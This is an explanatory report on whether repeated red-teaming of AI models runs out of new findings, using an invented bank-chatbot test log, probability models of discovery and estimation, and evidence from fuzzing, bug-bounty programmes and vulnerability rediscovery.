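# Does Red-Teaming for Known AI Failures Reach a Point of No New Findings?

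## What does it mean for a search for failures to be saturated?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, so that its makers learn of the failures before other people run into them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term's formal use to the US armed forces of the 1960s, where a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. The idea then spread to computer security, and from there to AI development.

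Many teams now red-team the same AI models, and many of these teams look for the same published kinds of failure. Their search might eventually become saturated, meaning that another team would find nothing new. Whether this has happened depends on what counts as new, and we can't interpret a lack of new findings without knowing why they stopped.

### Testers, tests and lists

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search, by people or teams assigned to the job, for a system's weak points and for ways to misuse it. For example, a bank might hire five people to spend a week trying to make its customer-service chatbot reveal other customers' data. Feffer and colleagues describe some red teams made up of hand-picked experts, others made up of crowdworkers or visitors to a live event, and others in which language models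 do the attacking.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) lists Toxigen, which tests for toxic text, among the benchmarks that use established prompts to measure a well-documented risk. Every model gets the same prompts, so the scores can be compared. Members of a red team can change their approach after every answer, but their results can't be compared in the same way. In this report, an "evaluator" is anyone who tests a model by either method.

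A failure here is one distinct, reproducible way in which a system does what it should not. A failure class is a named group of similar failures, such as leaking private data, and a failure taxonomy is a published list of these classes. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a well-known taxonomy for applications built on language models. Testers use taxonomies to plan their work and classify the results. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a red-teaming platform that records each finding with a severity grade, the input and response that serve as evidence, the method that produced them, and automatic tags for the matching categories in several public taxonomies, including OWASP's.

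### Three uses of one word

A search for failures has reached discovery saturation when further testing yields few or no failures that nobody has reported before. Saturation is specific to the search's testers, their methods and the system they test. A discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct failures found against the effort spent, flattens out as the search becomes saturated.

People also call a search saturated when no new *classes* of failure turn up. This is a weaker condition, because a team can find a hundred more ways to extract private data from a chatbot without adding a new class to its list.

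Benchmark saturation is different because it concerns a comparison between models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest observed on the test. If the scores bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which a later generation of models may end. Whether a benchmark is saturated therefore depends on which models exist at the time. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is a familiar example. Several leading models score above 90 on it, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers of the newest ones often leave it out of their reports.

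Benchmark saturation does not imply discovery saturation. If every leading model gets a perfect score on a benchmark of toxic prompts, the benchmark no longer separates the models or produces failures, but a red team using other prompts might still find a new failure quickly. A red team may also have exhausted what it can find in one model while a benchmark still ranks that model clearly below its rivals.

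### A small invented log

Suppose the bank's chatbot stays unchanged while three red teams, A, B and C, test it and file twelve reports in this order.

| Report | Team | What the chatbot did | Class | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Gave out another customer's address | Private data | New failure, new class |
| 2 | B | Invented a fee that the bank does not charge | False information | New failure, new class |
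| 3 | A | Discouraged a loan application because of a surname | Discrimination | New failure, new class |
| 4 | C | Gave out another customer's address | Private data | Duplicate of 1 |
| 5 | B | Gave out another customer's balance | Private data | New failure |
| 6 | C | Invented a fee that the bank does not charge | False information | Duplicate of 2 |
| 7 | A | Misstated the limit of deposit insurance | False information | New failure |
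| 8 | B | Gave out another customer's address | Private data | Duplicate of 1 |
| 9 | C | Offered worse terms to older customers | Discrimination | New failure |
| 10 | A | Gave out an employee's private telephone number | Private data | New failure |
| 11 | C | Gave out another customer's balance | Private data | Duplicate of 5 |
| 12 | B | Cited a banking regulation that does not exist | False information | New failure |

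All three classes of failure appear within the first three reports and the next nine add none, so the search for classes was saturated by report 3. The search for individual failures is still far from saturated, because five of those nine reports, including the last, contain a failure that no team had seen before.

The three classes may be enough for the bank to know which departments to involve, but they are of little use for predicting whether the chatbot will embarrass it next week.

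If the teams took their three classes from a published taxonomy and their form had no box for "other", they could not have logged a fourth class, whatever the chatbot did. The classes would have "saturated" as soon as each had one example.

### How finely to group

The table lists the address, the balance and the telephone number as three failures. An engineer might count by cause instead. Suppose she finds that all three come from one missing access check, that the chatbot invents fees, regulations and insurance limits because nobody connected it to the bank's own documents, and that the two cases of discrimination have separate causes. She would then count four failures in the twelve reports. A tester who counts by wording could call every conversation a separate failure if the teams worded each one differently.

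| What counts as "the same failure" | Distinct failures in the log | Report with the last new one |
|---|---|---|
| The same wording | 12 | 12 |
| The same behaviour | 8 | 12 |
| The same repair | 4 | 9 |
| The same class | 3 | 3 |

The chatbot and the teams are the same in every row, but the search looks endless at the top of the table and finished at the bottom. In the engineer's count, the last three reports add nothing new, so the search looks like it is just running out of new findings.

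Researchers who count failures make these choices differently. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses something like the engineer's rule, treating two failures as the same if the same mitigation would deal with both. It also tries a rule that counts a failure as new if its written description is not similar enough to any earlier one. In software testing, *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) counts defects by root cause, because the usual shortcut of sorting crashes by their outward signature can give a count that is much too high or much too low. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious add-ons for AI agents, separates three levels of sameness (identical files, identical text after tidying, and a shared template) rather than merging them into one definition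 of "the same attack".

Public taxonomies don't settle the matter either. The non-profit MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of more than 900 types of software weakness. The catalogue has four levels of abstraction, and as *RedCoder* (2025) explains, one vulnerability can belong under several entries. Two teams that use it may therefore file the same flaw under different numbers, and a careless reader of their reports would count it twice.

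There is probably no correct level of grouping. Grouping failures by repair suits a developer who has to fix them, but it requires working out their causes, which outside testers often cannot do. Grouping by behaviour needs only the transcript. It seems necessary for anyone who claims saturation to state the level at which they counted, and for anyone comparing two teams' counts to check that both used the same level.

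### What qualitative researchers mean by it

Social scientists have long used the term "saturation" for the point at which they can stop interviewing. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) traces it to Glaser and Strauss's 1967 account of grounded theory, a way of building theories from interviews and observations, and distinguishes four meanings that later writers have given it. Some researchers stop when the categories of their theory need no further development, and others when no new themes emerge from the analysis. By a looser standard, researchers stop when interviewees start repeating what earlier ones said. In the fourth meaning, researchers fix the themes in advance and collect data until each has enough examples. A red team does something very similar when it works through a taxonomy and ticks off the classes.

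Yu and colleagues brought this kind of stopping rule to AI safety. Their survey covers 210 safety benchmarks, which they found by keyword search in the main venues for machine learning, language processing and fairness research, and in a preprint library. They coded the benchmarks in batches, recording features such as how each one specifies risks and which metrics it uses. They defined saturation as the point at which further benchmarks no longer yielded new methodological patterns or new characteristics of the safety domain. After 160 benchmarks, they saw that successive batches of 10 to 15 added no substantively new pattern, and they continued to 210 to check whether this held.

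Those fifty extra benchmarks are decent evidence for Yu and colleagues' claim, which is about patterns in how people design benchmarks. That is a coarse unit, and each of the fifty was still a new benchmark with its own prompts. The claim also applies only to the pool they drew from. They kept only papers in English whose title or abstract matched their search terms, so they could have missed a tradition of testing that goes by other names, both at 160 benchmarks and at 210.

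Saunders and colleagues are wary of the extra round in general. They cite a study that declared saturation after ten interviews and then did two more to make sure, and they take this habit as a sign that researchers do not fully trust their own criterion. They argue that a claim of saturation uses the data already collected to predict what uncollected data would show. Only further collection could test that prediction. They suggest treating saturation as a matter of degree, which fits red-teaming well, because a log can support the claim that new failures have become rare at a given level of effort but not the claim that there are no more failures.

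Even the degree of saturation depends on settings that someone has to choose. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* lets researchers choose how many recent interviews to check and how little new information in them counts as a sign to stop. In the invented log, the engineer who groups by repair would stop at report 6 if she required three reports in a row with nothing new, and she would never see the worse terms for older customers in report 9. If she required six in a row, she would still be testing after report 12.

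### Two explanations for the same duplicates

A duplicate is a report of a failure that someone else has already found. Suppose the bank's three teams carry on for another month, and their next forty reports are all duplicates of the eight failures in the log.

The bank can't tell from the forty reports whether the chatbot has few failures left to find or the three teams are searching too similarly to find the rest. The teams may all write in English, pose as ordinary customers, keep their conversations short and plan from the same taxonomy. If so, they would miss a ninth failure that appears only in Polish, or only after an hour of conversation, and could go on filing duplicates for years.

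A high share of duplicates may mean that few failures remain or that the testers search alike, and the share alone is not enough to tell which. Statisticians can estimate how much remains unfound from how often the known failures recur, but these estimates depend on assumptions about how the testers search, which is what is in doubt.

Time pressure alone can lead testers to search in similar ways, even if they don't copy one another. Feffer and colleagues describe exercises in which evaluators with limited time kept probing the same risk area because it was easy to get harmful output there. Such testers produce many duplicates, which makes the search look thorough, while the areas that take patience go untested. Shared tools and incentives could have the same effect.

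Glaser and Strauss seem to have seen the danger, since their original definition requires researchers to seek out groups that stretch the diversity of the data before calling a category saturated. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* reports a similar caution from Guest, Bunce and Johnson, who warned that their own stopping point came from fairly similar interviewees and a focused question, and that a more varied group would probably need more interviews. For red-teaming, the corresponding property is evaluator diversity, the degree to which testers differ in which failures they are likely to find. So the bank would learn more from one Polish-speaking tester with a free week than from another forty reports by the same three teams. The comfortable explanation would become somewhat more plausible if she too found only the known eight failures, but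 three new ones would rule it out.

A *low* share of duplicates can also mislead. If the teams had divided the classes among themselves at the start, they would hardly ever have repeated one another, however few failures there were. The attack success rate, the figure red teams most often publish, does not show whether a search is saturated. It is the share of attempts that produce a failure, so it can be very high even if the chatbot has only one failure that is easy to trigger.

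### When the target moves

The twelve reports all concern one unchanged chatbot. Real developers fix the failures testers report, and they replace whole models, sometimes while testing is under way.

Either change alters what a flat discovery curve means. If the bank had added the missing access check right after report 5, reports 8, 10 and 11 could not have come in, and the employee's telephone number would never have entered the log. New findings would have become rarer because of the repair, not because any team had searched more thoroughly. If the bank had instead switched to a newer model after report 6, the switch might have caused the failures in reports 7, 9, 10 and 12. New failures after an update therefore do not show that the search of the old version was incomplete, and a month with few new findings on the old version is little evidence about the new one.

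A claim of saturation therefore needs to say which version of the model was tested. Feffer and colleagues include the exact version among the first questions they want red teams to answer before starting. Yu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to record, in addition to a label such as "GPT-4", the access point, the date, the settings and, where possible, a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. Without such records, nobody can tell afterwards whether two red teams tested the same thing.

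### How little direct evidence there is

The obvious study would give many independent red teams the same frozen model, have them log every failure under one rule for what counts as the same failure, and plot how the number of distinct failures grows as teams are added. There is little direct evidence of this kind. Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting red-teaming results, so outsiders can seldom pool different teams' findings or work out which of them overlap. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) finds a similar gap in research on language model errors. Published taxonomies give the number of failure types at the end of a study but don't show how that number grew. Measuring the growth would require drawing samples of different sizes from one fixed setting and counting the failure types in each. Most conclusions about many red teams testing one AI model are therefore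 inferred from probability theory and from similar cases, such as the long public record of people hunting for bugs in the same software.

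## What does probability theory predict when many testers search the same system?

The bank's forty duplicates could mean that the chatbot has few failures left to find or that the three teams search in similar ways. With some simple assumptions about the teams, we can calculate how many new failures and duplicates to expect in each case. We start with the simplest case, in which the teams are equally skilled and have no contact with one another.

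### The discovery formula

Take one failure, and suppose that any given team has a probability p of finding it. A team then misses it with probability 1 − p. If the teams work independently, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, because the probabilities of independent events multiply. The chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Adding up these chances over every failure in the system gives the expected number of distinct failures that k teams find between them:

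S(k) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Here pᵢ is the probability that one team finds failure i. The formula requires independence only between teams. If finding one failure makes a team more likely to find another, the sum still holds, because averages add whether or not the events are connected. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) uses the same formula for software testing, with test inputs in place of teams.

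Suppose a chatbot has 100 failures, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard. Each team has a 0.5 probability of finding each easy failure and a 0.01 probability of finding each hard one.

| Teams | Easy failures found | Hard failures found | Total | New failures expected from the next team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.8 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 16.6 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 3.9 | 23.3 | 1.1 |
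| 10 | 20.0 | 7.6 | 27.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 50.7 | 70.7 | 0.3 |

One team finds about 11 failures, ten teams find 28, and a hundred find 71. Ten teams find nearly all the easy failures. An eleventh team would still report about 11 failures, but about 93% would be duplicates and on average fewer than one would be new, even though 72 of the 100 failures are still undiscovered when it starts.

The discovery curve is also misleading, because it flattens before most of the failures have been found. The first team contributes 10.8 new failures and the eleventh only 0.7, but the twentieth still adds about 0.7, so the early drop does not mean that the next few teams will find nothing.

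### Why the next bug costs more than the last

Fuzzing is automated software testing that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. It is convenient for studying the discovery curve because a fuzzer makes and logs millions of attempts. Böhme and Falk wanted to know what a tester gains by running the same fuzzer on more machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They fuzzed each of the 263 programs in the largest set four times, for six hours each time. For another set of 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, they repeated the six-hour runs 20 times.

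They simulated the extra machines by dividing every time stamp by the number of machines. With 64 machines, a bug that took 64 minutes to appear on one machine counted as taking one minute. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn instantly and without overhead, so real machines would do worse.

With more machines, the same bugs turned up proportionally faster. In the set of 263 programs, one machine needed almost six hours to make 166 of the test runs crash, and 512 machines would have needed less than a minute. This speedup follows almost automatically from dividing the time stamps, but the number of new crashes depends on how the bugs are really spread. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of *new* crashes, so each further bug required a multiple of the machines needed for the previous one. A straight line against the logarithm of the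 number of machines explained more than 98% of the variation. On a smaller set of six programs, where AFL did the fuzzing and progress meant reaching new behaviour in the program, three of the six showed even smaller gains from adding machines.

Böhme and Falk illustrate the law with an invented case. Google's fuzzer has stopped finding bugs when run on 25,000 machines. Google runs it on 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By the law, an attacker who then wanted to find five more in a month with the same fuzzer would need at least 250 million machines.

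This happens because some bugs are harder to find than others. A tester can expect to find a bug after about 1/p attempts, so with twice the effort, a tester can expect to find bugs that are half as likely to turn up. Suppose a system has ten failures with p = 1/2, ten with p = 1/4, ten with p = 1/8, and so on. The discovery formula predicts that one team finds ten of them, eight teams find about 34, and each further doubling of the number of teams adds close to ten more. Böhme and Falk also got a roughly constant gain per doubling when they simulated 1,000 bugs with a similar spread of difficulty. They note that the law fails if all bugs are equally hard to find or if there is only one bug.

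The exponential pattern also fails for the chatbot with 20 easy and 80 hard failures. Doubling from 10 to 20 teams adds seven failures, while doubling from 50 to 100 adds nineteen, because the later teams are working through a large block of equally hard failures. So we can't assume that red-teaming requires exponentially more effort without knowing how the difficulty of AI failures is distributed.

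Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, describe the same decline with a power law. In their model, the rate of discovery at time t is C × t^(−α), where C is roughly the initial rate and α measures how quickly new vulnerabilities become harder to find. The total number of discoveries approaches a ceiling if α is above 1 and grows without limit if α is below 1. With α = 2, nine tenths of all the discoveries a tester will make after the first week come by the end of week ten. Lohn and Jackson take values of 2 to 4 for simple fuzzers from earlier experiments, and about 0.4 for the crowd in a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for the bugs they report. With α = 0.4, doubling the search time still increases the total by about half.

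The exact values of α are uncertain. Böhme and Falk's straight line corresponds to α = 1, where the total grows without limit but extremely slowly, while Lohn and Jackson use values of 2 to 4 for fuzzers. The experiments involved different fuzzers and programs, so both could be correct for their own cases. Lohn and Jackson also acknowledge that no real program has infinitely many vulnerabilities, so a search with α below 1 must eventually slow down, but they see no sign of that yet in the human data.

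### What happens when teams specialise

So far, every team has had the same chance of finding any given failure. Now suppose a system has 80 failures, split evenly among five specialisms, such as different languages. Each team finds each of the 16 failures in its own specialism with probability 0.5 and never finds any others. A team therefore finds eight failures on average, and ten teams report about 80 findings in total, counting duplicates, whichever teams the organiser picks.

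| How the ten teams were chosen | Distinct failures | Duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| All from one specialism | 16 | 64 |
| Specialism drawn by lot for each team | 52 | 28 |
| Two teams from each specialism | 60 | 20 |

Ten teams from one specialism find practically all of its 16 failures, and a hundred more such teams could not find any others. Two teams from each specialism find three quarters of the 80. The teams are equally productive in every row, so a manager comparing how many failures each team reported would see no difference between them.

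Another team from the same specialism can still be the better choice. Suppose the only available outsiders are beginners, who find each failure in their own specialism with probability 0.1 and so add 1.6 new failures on average. A second expert team from the original specialism adds four on average, a third adds two and a fourth adds one. The bank should therefore hire the second and third expert teams before the beginners, and the beginners before the fourth. Diversity becomes more valuable as the search goes on, because each additional team of similar testers finds fewer new failures.

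### Independent teams that miss the same things

Software engineers faced a related problem decades ago. If several teams write the same program separately, a system can run all the versions and compare their answers. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, so that two would rarely be wrong at once. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built a probability model of coinciding errors around a function that describes how prone programmers are to make mistakes that cause different versions to fail together.

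Some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. If a randomly chosen version fails on a given input with probability θ, two versions written independently both fail on it with probability θ². Over all inputs, the average of θ² equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. This variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult. So versions written by programmers who never spoke to each other still fail together more often than their separate failure rates would suggest.

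The same algebra applies to testers if we replace "the version fails on this input" with "the team misses this failure". In the chatbot with 20 easy and 80 hard failures, a team misses a randomly chosen failure 89.2% of the time. Two teams both miss it 83.4% of the time, not the 79.6% given by squaring 89.2%. The difference of 3.8 percentage points is exactly the variance of the miss probability across failures. The error grows with more teams. Ten teams find 28 of the 100 failures, while a planner who knew only the average miss rate and treated all failures as equally hard would expect them to find 68.

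In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the variance is replaced by the covariance between the two, which measures whether the same inputs are difficult under both methods. This covariance can be negative if inputs that are difficult for one method are easy for the other, and the versions then fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood draws the same conclusion for components in general in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, though he presents it as a theoretical possibility.

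The specialist teams show all three cases. Two teams from the same specialism both miss a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, and two teams from different specialisms both miss it 80% of the time. If the misses were independent, the figure would be 81%. The effect that lowers the figure from 81% to 80% for two teams also produces the difference between 52 and 60 failures in the table for ten teams.

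Organisers of red-teaming have to choose between these models. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains that in Eckhardt and Lee's model, teams work as they choose and their software versions differ only by chance, while in Littlewood and Miller's model, a higher authority requires the teams to work differently. Hiring ten red teams and telling each to do its best follows the first model, and assigning them different languages or types of user follows the second. But an organiser can only assign differences she has thought of. If the remaining failures appear only after an hour of conversation and all ten teams have ten minutes, spreading the teams over five languages won't help find them.

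### Estimating what is left from the reports

In the examples we know every p in advance, but a real red team has only its reports. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a solution from ecology, where biologists estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they have caught. It treats each test input as a caught animal and each distinct behaviour of the program as a species. Its central hypothesis is that almost all the information about undiscovered species comes from the species seen only once or twice, so we would learn very little about undiscovered failures from one that every tester finds.

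The first estimate that he uses goes back to Alan Turing's work on the Enigma codes, which the statistician I. J. Good later published. It gives the chance that the next finding will be new:

chance that the next finding is new ≈ (failures reported exactly once) / (all reports)

This works because, if we pull one report at random from a pile of n, its failure is missing from the rest exactly when that failure was reported only once. So the share of reports that describe such failures is the chance that a randomly chosen report would have been new, given all the others. That should be close to the chance that the next report will be new.

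Five behaviours appeared only once in the bank's twelve reports, which gives an estimate of 5/12, or 42%. When the same reports are grouped by repair, two repairs appear only once, and the estimate drops to 17%. Grouping by class gives 0%, and grouping by wording gives 100%. The formula does not determine which grouping is right.

Twelve reports are also far too few for an accurate estimate. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) proves that the estimator's mean squared error for n independent reports is at most about 0.608/n, leaving out terms that matter only for small samples. Taking the square root gives a typical error of up to 8 percentage points for 100 reports. Reducing that error to 2 points in the worst case takes about 1,500 reports. The error is largest when a system has slightly more failures than there are reports and all the failures are equally likely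 to turn up.

The second estimate concerns the total number of failures. It carries the name Chao2, after the statistician Anne Chao, and it needs only a list of which teams found which failures:

total ≥ failures found + (failures found by exactly one team)² / (2 × failures found by exactly two teams)

Suppose ten teams have found 80 failures, including 30 found by only one team and 15 found by exactly two. The formula gives 80 + 900/30 = 110, so at least 30 failures remain undiscovered. A more exact version multiplies the second term by (k − 1)/k for k teams, which lowers the total to 107.

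The formula comes from the case where the rare failures are all equally hard to find and an average of λ teams find each one. The numbers of failures that zero, one and two teams find are then roughly in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third gives the first, which is the number of failures nobody has found. If the rare failures differ in difficulty, the hardest ones leave more failures undiscovered than the formula estimates, so the result is a lower bound, at least on average over many searches.

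The same list also gives the chance that the next finding is new. When a team can report several failures, Böhme divides the number of failures that only one team found by the total number of findings, counting a failure once for every team that found it. If four teams on average found each of the other 35 failures, the ten teams have 200 findings, and the chance is about 30/200, or 15%.

We can check both estimates on the chatbot with 20 easy and 80 hard failures, where we know the answer. Ten teams searching it produce 108 findings on average, of which 7.5 are failures that only one team found. The first estimate is then 7%, which is almost exactly right. Chao2 gives a total of about 50, which is half the true number. The next team's report is much easier to predict than the total because the 72 undiscovered failures are so hard to find that they will make up only a small part of that report.

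If all ten teams come from a single specialism, the estimated chance of a new finding is well below 1%, and the Chao2 estimate of the total is 16. These estimates are correct for an eleventh team from the same specialism. But every finding from a team in any other specialism would be new, and no one could have predicted that from the first ten teams' reports.

Böhme states that his estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. He also assumes that the probability of hitting each species stays roughly the same throughout the search, and that the tester can reliably tell which species an input belongs to.

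He tested the estimates by running a version of AFL ten times on each of six open-source programs, with each run lasting 100 hours. A species here was a path through the program's code. For four of the programs, the estimated total settled to within 10% of its final value in the first 12 hours, and for the other two this took 48 hours. The test was fairly lenient because the final value was itself an estimate made at 100 hours, not a count of all the paths.

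The exceptions matter more for red-teaming. The image library libjpeg-turbo produced false plateaus, where the curve flattened and then jumped. In one of its ten runs, the count stayed near 2,000 paths until about hour 65 and then rose to 2,500. Böhme attributes such jumps to events such as the fuzzer finding a "magic number", a value the program checks for before it processes the input further. All the code behind the check then becomes reachable at once. For libxml2, which reads XML files, the estimated share of paths found fell from 67% to 66% between hour 48 and hour 100, although the fuzzer found about 1,000 more paths in that time. When he let these runs continue to 800 hours, the average count rose from about 7,700 to about 10,800.

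The estimate can also be too high, even though the formula is meant to give a lower bound. In the first few hours on the video library ffmpeg, the estimated total was more than six times its final value, because AFL builds on its own successes, so its chances of finding each path keep changing. This is a reason not to use the formula early in a search.

### Two teams and their overlap

With only two teams there is an even simpler method. Ecologists call it capture-recapture: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. For red teams, the first team's findings are the marked fish. Suppose team A finds a failures, team B finds b, and c failures appear on both lists. If B is equally likely to find any failure, whether or not A found it, then B's share of A's list should match B's share of all N failures. So c/a = b/N, and therefore

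N = a × b / c

If two teams each find 20 failures and ten of those are the same, the estimated total is 40. A smaller overlap means that more failures remain to be found.

Shared habits make this estimate too low. Suppose two teams in the example with 80 failures come from the same specialism. Each finds eight of the 16 failures within its reach, and on average they share four. The estimate is 8 × 8 / 4 = 16, which is right for their specialism but misses the other 64 failures. The result also looks trustworthy, because two competent teams on a nearly finished search would be expected to share half their findings.

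The method fails even when teams have no specialisms. In the chatbot with 20 easy and 80 hard failures, each team finds 10.8 on average and two teams share about five, nearly all of them easy, so the estimate is 23 failures instead of 100. The cause is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When some failures are easier to find than others, two independent teams share more findings than they would if all failures were equally easy to find, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

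Teams that deliberately search in different places produce the opposite error. If two teams from different specialisms find no failures in common, the formula divides by zero, and if they happen to share one, the estimate can be several times too high. An organiser who wants to use capture-recapture therefore has a reason not to split up the work, even though she should split it up to find as many failures as possible.

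### Which assumptions hold for red teams

**Independence between teams** is probably the weakest assumption. Red teams read the same papers, use the same tools and, as Feffer and colleagues observed, drift towards whatever produces results quickly. The formulas treat the resulting overlap in findings as a property of the chatbot.

Contact between teams can also help. In a small additional experiment, Böhme and Falk ran up to 32 fuzzers side by side. The fuzzers that learned from their own successes without sharing them scaled little better than fuzzers that learned nothing, while those that shared useful inputs did much better. Red teams that share partial successes might also find more than isolated ones, but their findings would no longer count as independent evidence about how much is left to find.

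**Constant probabilities** are also a doubtful assumption. People learn during an exercise, and a team that gets past one safeguard on Thursday may find ten failures on Friday, much like a fuzzer that gets past a magic number. Böhme argues that for AFL the problem fades with time, since the fuzzer changes its behaviour only when it discovers something and discoveries become rarer. The argument is less convincing for human testers, who also change their approach when they are bored or when a colleague publishes a new method.

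Red teams could keep **complete records of duplicates**, but often don't. All the estimates depend on knowing how many times each failure turned up. If testers see a list of known failures and avoid them, or don't report what they assume others have reported, nearly every failure in the log will appear only once and the search will look much less finished than it is. For this reason, Böhme's framework excludes software tools that work through a program systematically and never take the same path twice.

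Böhme's analysis can apply to a chatbot that answers the same question differently each time. He requires that the same input always produce the same behaviour, but he allows the random element to count as part of the input. A failure that appears in one conversation out of fifty then has a smaller p than if it appeared every time.

Finally, the **size of the sample** can be very different. In one of Böhme's examples, the fuzzer made 125 million attempts within a day, whereas a red-teaming exercise may involve a handful of teams. In the bank's log, five behaviours were each found by only one team and two others by exactly two teams, so Chao2 gives a total of about 14 failures (or 12 with the correction for three teams). If a second team had also reported just one of those five, the estimate would have dropped from 14 to 11.

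## What happened when many people searched the same software for bugs?

For years, software companies have paid outsiders to look for bugs, and many keep public records of who reported what and when. We can use these records to compare a real crowd with the independent teams in the discovery formula. The records are imperfect for this because companies keep them to pay people and fix bugs, not to estimate how many bugs are left.

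### Thirty-five bounty programmes

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports and payments between organisations and the researchers who look for bugs. The data are the rewards each programme paid and the payment dates, up to February 2016.

Most programmes received a burst of reports in the first weeks after launch, then slowly declined in reports per week. Across all 35, the typical number of discoveries per week fell roughly as t^(−0.40), where t is the time since launch and the exponent has an error of about 0.04. On that curve, a programme gets 40% as many discoveries in week 10 as in week 1, and 16% as many in week 100. This rate of decline matches the value of α that Lohn and Jackson use for bounty crowds.

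The fit is fairly loose. Twitter's programme found bugs at an almost constant rate, and discoveries at the social network VKontakte peaked months after launch. Maillart and colleagues also write that most discoveries came in the initial peak, but the fitted curve puts only about a quarter of the first hundred weeks' discoveries in the first ten. In many programmes, the rate of discovery probably fell faster at the start than the curve suggests.

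The decline could mean that the easy bugs were running out or that people had stopped looking. Maillart and colleagues tested this by checking whether existing programmes received fewer reports in months when new ones opened. In the simplest version of their model, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at every existing programme, and the effect was negative in all four versions. Older programmes lost fewer reports than younger ones, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

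Money seems to explain much of why researchers moved between programmes. Within one programme, later bugs paid more, but researchers found them so rarely that the expected payoff fell as they went on. Across all programmes, the expected payoff rose slightly. A researcher who wants to earn a living therefore has good reason to leave a programme that still has plenty of bugs. This means a curve of discoveries over calendar time can flatten because researchers have left. Maillart and colleagues had no data on hours worked, so they could not plot discoveries against effort.

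The paper's second main result is that each researcher finds a limited number of bugs in any one programme. The share of researchers with more than x rewards from a programme falls as x^(−1.63), so doubling x cuts the share by about two thirds. The paper also reports an upper limit on a researcher's rewards from one programme, but its size is uncertain because the paper gives it as about 40 in one place and about 400 in another.

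Maillart and colleagues explain the limit with an older theory of software testing, in which each tester's skills and habits expose the program to slightly different conditions. A researcher who has found the bugs her approach can reveal will make little further progress, but a newcomer with a different approach may find more. They conclude that companies should put more effort into recruiting new people than into keeping their best performers. This fits the example of the specialist teams in the previous section. However, the data don't record anyone's skills, so they can't show whether someone who stopped after three bugs ran out of ideas or moved to a new programme that paid better.

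The third result seems to favour hiring more testers, since it showed no sign of diminishing returns. The total number of bugs found in a programme grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, with an error of about 0.03, so a programme with twice as many researchers yielded about 2.14 times as many bugs.

I don't think this can be read directly as a discovery curve, because under the discovery formula, independent searchers of one unchanging system could not produce it.

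A second group of researchers can at best find as many bugs as the first, and some will be duplicates. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each researcher who joins attracts others and sets off further discoveries. A simpler explanation is that they compared different programmes. A company with a lot of software and generous rewards will attract more researchers and also have more bugs to find. A company therefore can't use the exponent to predict what would happen if it doubled its own number of researchers.

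### How often two people find the same bug

Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years. Then an engineer at Google and a team at the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it separately within a few days of each other. Security researchers call this rediscovery, and they care about it because a government that keeps a vulnerability secret risks someone else finding it.

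The largest public count is in *Taking Stock* (2017), by Herr, Schneier and Morris. They collected more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% overall had been reported by at least two parties. They also describe earlier work by Andy Ozment, who looked at how often Microsoft's security bulletins credited more than one discoverer.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied data that their employer, the policy research institute RAND Corporation, had obtained on more than 200 exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A private group had built these exploits between 2002 and 2016, using vulnerabilities that had no public fix. Ablon and Bogart checked how many of those vulnerabilities outsiders had since found and disclosed.

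| Vulnerabilities | Share that someone else also found | Time allowed for the second find |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | Just under 8% | Until the fix |
| Chrome | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) | Until the fix |
| Firefox | 14% | Until the fix |
| Android | 21.9% (77 of 352) | Until the fix |
| OpenSSL | 2 of 57 | Until the fix |
| Private stock of exploits | 0.87% | 90 days |
| The same stock | 5.76% | One year |
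| The same stock | About 40% | Up to 14 years |

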